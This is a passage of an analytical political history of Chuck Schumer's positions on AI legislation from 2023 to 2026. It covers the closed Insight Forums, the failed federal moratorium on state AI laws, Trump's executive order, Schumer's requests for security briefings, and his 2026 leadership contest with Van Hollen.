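Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg, of the advocacy group CAIDP, acknowledged that Schumer blamed Republicans, but argued that his closed meetings had "contributed to the outcome". Without public hearings, they wrote, neither the press nor the public had much understanding of the proposals or of the need to act. They published this argument in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) on 30 November 2026, the day before Senate Democrats chose Schumer as their next Majority Leader. They wanted to influence the leadership contest, but they had already raised the concern in June 2023, when they wrote to Schumer to ask him to open the meetings and release the materials.

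Senators from both parties had complained too. Josh Hawley refused to attend the first forum, which he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech" (Jalonick and O'Brien, *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours*, 2023). Lindsey Graham compared it to consulting beer distributors about alcohol problems (Communications Daily, *Schumer's AI Forum Divides Republicans*, 2023). Warren objected that senators had to listen without asking questions.

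Schumer said more about why he chose the forums' format than about why they were closed. In the May 2024 interview he said that people with opposing views had talked to one another there instead of just making opening statements. VentureBeat reported that when he announced the forums, he did not mention that the first would be closed. He later praised its discussions as "candid, unvarnished, direct" in Senate Democrats' *Floor Remarks On The Upcoming Second Bipartisan AI Insight Forum*, which suggests that he valued the frankness that privacy allowed. After the first forum he told reporters that future ones could be open to the public, according to Axios (2023), but all nine were closed.

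The public got a partial record. Schumer's office released participants' statements, including those in *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*. MeriTalk reported that he said the forums would run alongside ordinary committee hearings. The committees also debated the bills at public markups. But outsiders could not see how the executives answered their critics in the room, or what the senators thought of these exchanges.

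It is difficult to link the closed forums to any particular defeat. Hawley boycotted the first forum and still cosponsored the election deepfake ban. Cruz objected to regulation, and opening the forums would not have addressed that. Even years of public campaigning by parents did not get the Kids Online Safety Act into law. It passed the Senate easily, but House leaders resisted it. More public attention might have won the AI bills some Senate votes, but Hickok and Rotenberg do not identify a senator who would have changed sides.

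### How the explanations fit together

Most of these explanations are compatible. Cruz and a few colleagues had objected to the bills since the summer, the late start left Schumer little time to get around them, and the election made it easy for them to wait. Schumer also chose to spend the remaining floor time on nominations. The closed forums may have weakened public support for the bills, but the evidence for that is weaker.

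The election's effect is less clear. If Democrats had kept the Senate, Johnson would still have been Speaker in December and Cruz would still have been the senior Republican on Commerce. The $32 billion and the ban on election deepfakes would almost certainly have failed anyway. The research bills and the AI Safety Institute would have had a better chance, because Republicans could not have expected to take over the Senate a few weeks later. Private accounts from Johnson, McConnell and Cruz could be better evidence on this than Schumer's speech.

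## Schumer's AI positions as Minority Leader, 2025 to 2026

On 27 January 2025, seven weeks after telling the Senate that the 2024 AI talks had failed, Schumer opened a floor speech as Minority Leader by briefly discussing DeepSeek. The Chinese company's new model came close to the best American ones, apparently at much lower cost. Schumer repeated others' comparison to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. According to the Congressional Record, he said the news was "precisely why I made AI a top priority" and hoped that the bipartisan work would continue "in a more robust way this year".

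The six-sentence passage is about competition with China. Schumer did not mention safety, elections or jobs, which had taken up much of the AI Insight Forums, and he did not name a bill. This is too little evidence to show that he had changed his mind, and his 2023 framework had also put innovation first. But the main AI dispute in the Senate that year was over preemption of state law, which he and his colleagues had left out of the Roadmap.

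### The moratorium on state AI laws

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into the budget reconciliation bill that contained President Trump's tax cuts. Ted Cruz, chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, had raised the idea at a hearing that month. A plain ban on state laws had little to do with the budget, so it was vulnerable to a challenge under the Byrd rule.

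Cruz therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal money. States would have to observe what he now called a "temporary pause" to remain eligible for funds from a programme that expands broadband access. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, found that this version complied with the Byrd rule, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington. The blog described the condition as applying to additional funds, but Maria Cantwell, now the senior Democrat on Commerce, said the wording put $42 billion at risk, almost the whole programme.

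Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, opposed the pause because it threatened state laws on child safety and consumer privacy. Tennessee also had the ELVIS Act, which restricts AI imitations of an artist's voice and had strong support from Nashville's music industry. In late June, she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that would have shortened the pause to five years and exempted laws on children's online safety and on people's voices and likenesses, while keeping the link to broadband money.

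Critics warned that, despite the exemptions, states could still lose the power to enforce a rule that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, Brown and O'Brien (2025) reported in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, expected long court fights over what counted as a burden. Blackburn withdrew from the deal less than 24 hours after making it, according to Andrews in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*.

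On the night of 30 June, Blackburn and Cantwell introduced an amendment to remove the whole provision. The Senate adopted it 99 to 1 after 4 a.m. the next day, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed. Cruz, who had withdrawn the compromise, voted for removal. Trump signed the bill on 4 July without the moratorium.

Supporters of the moratorium wanted one national rule instead of 50 different state rules. OpenAI's Sam Altman had told Cruz that it was "very difficult to imagine" complying with 50 sets of regulation, and others argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies competing with China. TechNet, a technology trade association, said a pause would help Congress and the companies write a national framework together.

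Opponents of the moratorium included 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, and think tanks ranging from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress. They said it would remove protections that states had already enacted. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who had sued a chatbot company over her son's suicide, wrote that the moratorium would let companies market dangerous products "with impunity". Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, objected that it offered "nothing in return at the federal level".

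Steyer's objection was the strongest. The moratorium would have suspended state rules without creating national ones, though complying with fifty different sets of rules is a real burden, especially for a small company. The TAKE IT DOWN Act covered intimate images, and Congress had passed little else that regulated AI companies. TechNet assumed that Congress would fill the gap, but Blackburn argued from experience that it would not. "This body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology," she told the Senate, and she listed bills on privacy and artists' rights that had failed while states passed their own. The AI bills that failed under Schumer in 2024 supported her case.

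### How much Schumer's leadership mattered

Tillis cast the only vote against removing the AI moratorium, so Schumer must have voted to remove it. That is weak evidence of his views, because Cruz voted the same way. Inside Privacy, Andrews, and Brown and O'Brien do not quote Schumer on the moratorium, and Cantwell's account, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, does not mention him. He may well have spoken against the moratorium elsewhere, but these sources establish only how he voted.

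The contest had been closer than the lopsided result suggests. The amendment needed a simple majority, or 51 votes if all 100 senators voted. Democrats had 47 seats, and Andrews counted four Republicans, including Blackburn, who had openly opposed the provision from the start of the Senate debate. Together they had exactly 51 votes. While Blackburn supported the compromise, the opponents were apparently one vote short, and an amendment fails on a tie. This count is approximate because other Republicans may have had private doubts, but it fits Steyer's remark that the moratorium had looked as if it might survive hours earlier. It also suggests that Blackburn's change of mind mattered more than anything a Democrat did that night.

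Cantwell did most of the visible Democratic work. She led a letter from her committee's Democrats demanding a markup, and held a public discussion with Blackburn and the attorneys general of Washington and Tennessee. She offered the amendment with Ed Markey of Massachusetts, then offered the same text with Blackburn. A senator's press release naturally emphasizes her own role, but Inside Privacy also credited Cantwell, Markey and Blackburn, along with the Republican Susan Collins.

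Schumer's contribution was probably to help keep his party together. The four Republican dissenters would not have been enough without all 47 Democrats. But Democrats were easy to unite on this issue, because they were being asked to weaken state consumer protection in a Republican tax bill that they all opposed. If Schumer had to persuade any of them, he did it in private.

### The defence bill and the executive order

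Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn, this time through the NDAA. The White House and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, pressed negotiators to add a pause on state AI laws. Cruz had also made a moratorium a priority for much of the year. Markey and Elizabeth Warren wrote to their colleagues that a moratorium would prevent states from responding to urgent risks.

Some Republicans were opposed too. Josh Hawley had said in October that it was "crazy" to override states that protected children from online exploitation and deepfake pornography. Mike Rounds, who had run the Insight Forums with Schumer, preferred to let state laws stand at least until there was a national standard. Roll Call's *Trump pledges executive action to counter state AI laws* reported that the compromise defence bill, released on 7 December 2025, contained no moratorium.

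Schumer had more bargaining power this time, because Democrats could filibuster the NDAA and party leaders often help decide what goes into it. He may have helped keep the moratorium out, but Roll Call named Markey and Warren as Democratic opponents and reported nothing that Schumer said or did. Republican divisions might have stopped the proposal without him.

Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order relied on lawsuits and federal funding. It required the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of those it considered onerous. The department had to set conditions for states' access to broadband funds, and other agencies had to consider similar conditions on their grants. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal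 law, which would need Congress's approval.

Trump made the same argument as the moratorium's supporters, that companies could not seek approval in 50 places. Alexandra Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology replied that the order was meant to "chill" state oversight and did nothing about the harm AI systems cause. At the signing, Trump said companies should not have to go to California and New York for approval. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had already attacked a leaked draft as an attempt to shield big corporations. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025) quoted Hochul but not Schumer, New York's senior senator.

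Schumer's position on preemption is only partly known. He voted to remove one moratorium on state AI rules, but that vote doesn't settle whether he would accept a federal law that replaced state rules with strong national ones. A Majority Leader who needs Republican votes is more likely to face that choice.

### Chip exports and the request for a briefing

In 2026 Schumer turned to the security risks of the most capable AI systems. Anthropic, an American AI company, had limited the release of its Mythos model because the model was good at finding software flaws that attackers could exploit. Schumer wrote to Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, asking for a plan to protect state and local governments from such attacks. He praised Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for using the model defensively, but wanted it and similar efforts to include those governments. He wrote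 that it was "glaringly obvious" that the department needed an updated plan, according to MeriTalk's *Schumer Presses DHS for Frontier AI Cyber Response Plan for SLTT Governments*.

In September he asked the Trump administration to give all senators a classified briefing on AI. He wanted officials to explain how they tested powerful models before release, since the government had not published its testing framework. He also asked how they would defend hospitals, water systems, power grids and elections against attacks that used AI. His reasons included industry leaders' warnings about the pace of development.

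In the request, Schumer also asked what the administration was doing to keep advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, where they could support its technological and military development. He clearly favoured export controls, but *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026) noted that he did not announce a new restriction. It is hard to tell from his question which chips he would allow American companies to sell, or whether he would write the limits into law instead of leaving them to the president.

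Schumer had announced such a briefing himself in 2023, in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks Announcing Historic and Vital All Senators Briefings*, when he led the Senate and a Democratic administration was in office. In 2026 he had to ask a Republican administration for one, and his request did not include a date or the names of the officials who would attend. He said Congress might need to act if the administration did not, and called for "serious guardrails that earn the trust of the American public". He emphasized safety more than he had in the DeepSeek speech, but still did not offer a bill.

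### The 2026 leadership contest

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland announced on 12 November that he would challenge Schumer for the leadership. AI had become a larger public concern since 2024. Hickok and Rotenberg cited an NBC News exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their congressional vote.

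John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to both candidates on 19 November. He wrote that the Senate was "acting too slowly" on AI and that its next leader should have "a day-one plan for responsible regulation". Hickenlooper (2026) wanted outside evaluators to check AI systems, measures against cyber and biological risks, and clear rules to hold companies accountable. He asked the candidates to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable versions of themselves, because people might lose control of the process.

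He also suggested a select committee, a special Senate panel that would work on AI alongside the existing committees. Ruben Gallego of Arizona had already proposed the idea to Schumer and the Republican leader, John Thune, in a letter that his office announced in *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*.

Van Hollen held a news conference on AI the same day as Hickenlooper's letter. He said "the Senate moves like a glacier" compared with how fast AI's risks were arriving. Popli (2026), in *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer*, said the event marked one of the clearest policy differences between Van Hollen and Schumer. Van Hollen wanted mandatory safeguards, liability for companies whose products cause harm, and new Senate procedures to stop powerful corporate interests from holding up bills indefinitely.

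He gave more detail in his reply to Hickenlooper on 22 November:

- The Senate would move quickly on bipartisan bills to protect families from higher electricity costs caused by data centres, act against AI scams, require independent evaluation of leading companies' models and strengthen export controls. Developers would also be liable for risks from models they used only internally. He wanted basic safety measures within 100 days.
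- A joint committee of both chambers would work on longer-term legislation.
- Existing committees would get more power to oversee the industry.

Reports differed on whether Van Hollen's AI plan included a ban on recursive self-improvement. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) presented a ban as part of the plan. But Van Hollen was much more cautious in his letter, writing that the joint committee should "urgently examine whether to prohibit" it, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Van Hollen AI Plan* (2026). Bot Mutiny also pointed out that he had not supplied bill text, a cost estimate or penalties.

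In a passage aimed at Schumer's record, Van Hollen cited the American Innovation and Choice Online Act as an example of a bipartisan bill that deserved full consideration. "One person should not have the power to stop it," he wrote. Demand Progress had accused Schumer of holding back this and other competition bills.

Schumer did not respond to Van Hollen's plan point by point, but a spokesperson told Newsweek that he had been working for months with incoming committee chairs and other Democrats on an AI agenda so that they could "hit the ground running" in January. The spokesperson said AI would be "a top priority" and that Democrats were preparing "comprehensive legislation" to address risks to national security, workers and consumers while keeping the country at the forefront of innovation. These aims resemble those of Schumer's 2023 plan. The statement included no commitments on independent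 testing, liability or a select committee, so Van Hollen's plan was more specific, though neither was yet a bill.

Senate Democrats met on 1 December and re-elected Schumer by 38 votes to 12. The ballot was secret, but two news organisations obtained the same figures. ABC News' *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen* (2026) cited two people familiar with the result, and Lee's *The Senators Who Voted for Van Hollen Over Schumer* (2026) cited Senate sources. The votes total 50, but Democrats will have 56 seats in January. ABC News could not establish whether some senators were absent or abstained.

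AI policy did not decide the contest between Schumer and Van Hollen, who agreed on most issues. Van Hollen mainly argued that the party needed a new face after Schumer's decade as leader. Some senators wanted a younger spokesman or better chances of promotion, according to MPR News' *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen* (2026), and progressive groups campaigned for Schumer's removal. Schumer's allies said the election victory proved that his strategy and choice of candidates had worked. Even Markey, who had fought the moratorium, did not mention AI when he announced his vote for Van Hollen, saying instead that the caucus had needed a choice.

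Schumer described his programme on 7 December, in Associated Press' *Schumer tells AP Democratic majority will start with bills on stock trading* (2026). The first group of bills would include a ban on stock trading by government officials, the return of health insurance tax credits and the repeal of Trump's tariff increases. Stricter guardrails on AI were in a second, "medium-term" group that needed more time in committee. Schumer wanted to begin with bills that were simple to draft. This order is hard to reconcile with Hickenlooper's "day-one plan", and it seems slower than Van Hollen's 100 days, though Schumer gave no date.

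The day before the interview, Schumer announced that he would retire from the Senate when his term ends in two years. With 56 seats, Democrats will need at least four Republicans to end debate on an AI bill unless they change the filibuster. Schumer has not said whether he would support changing it.
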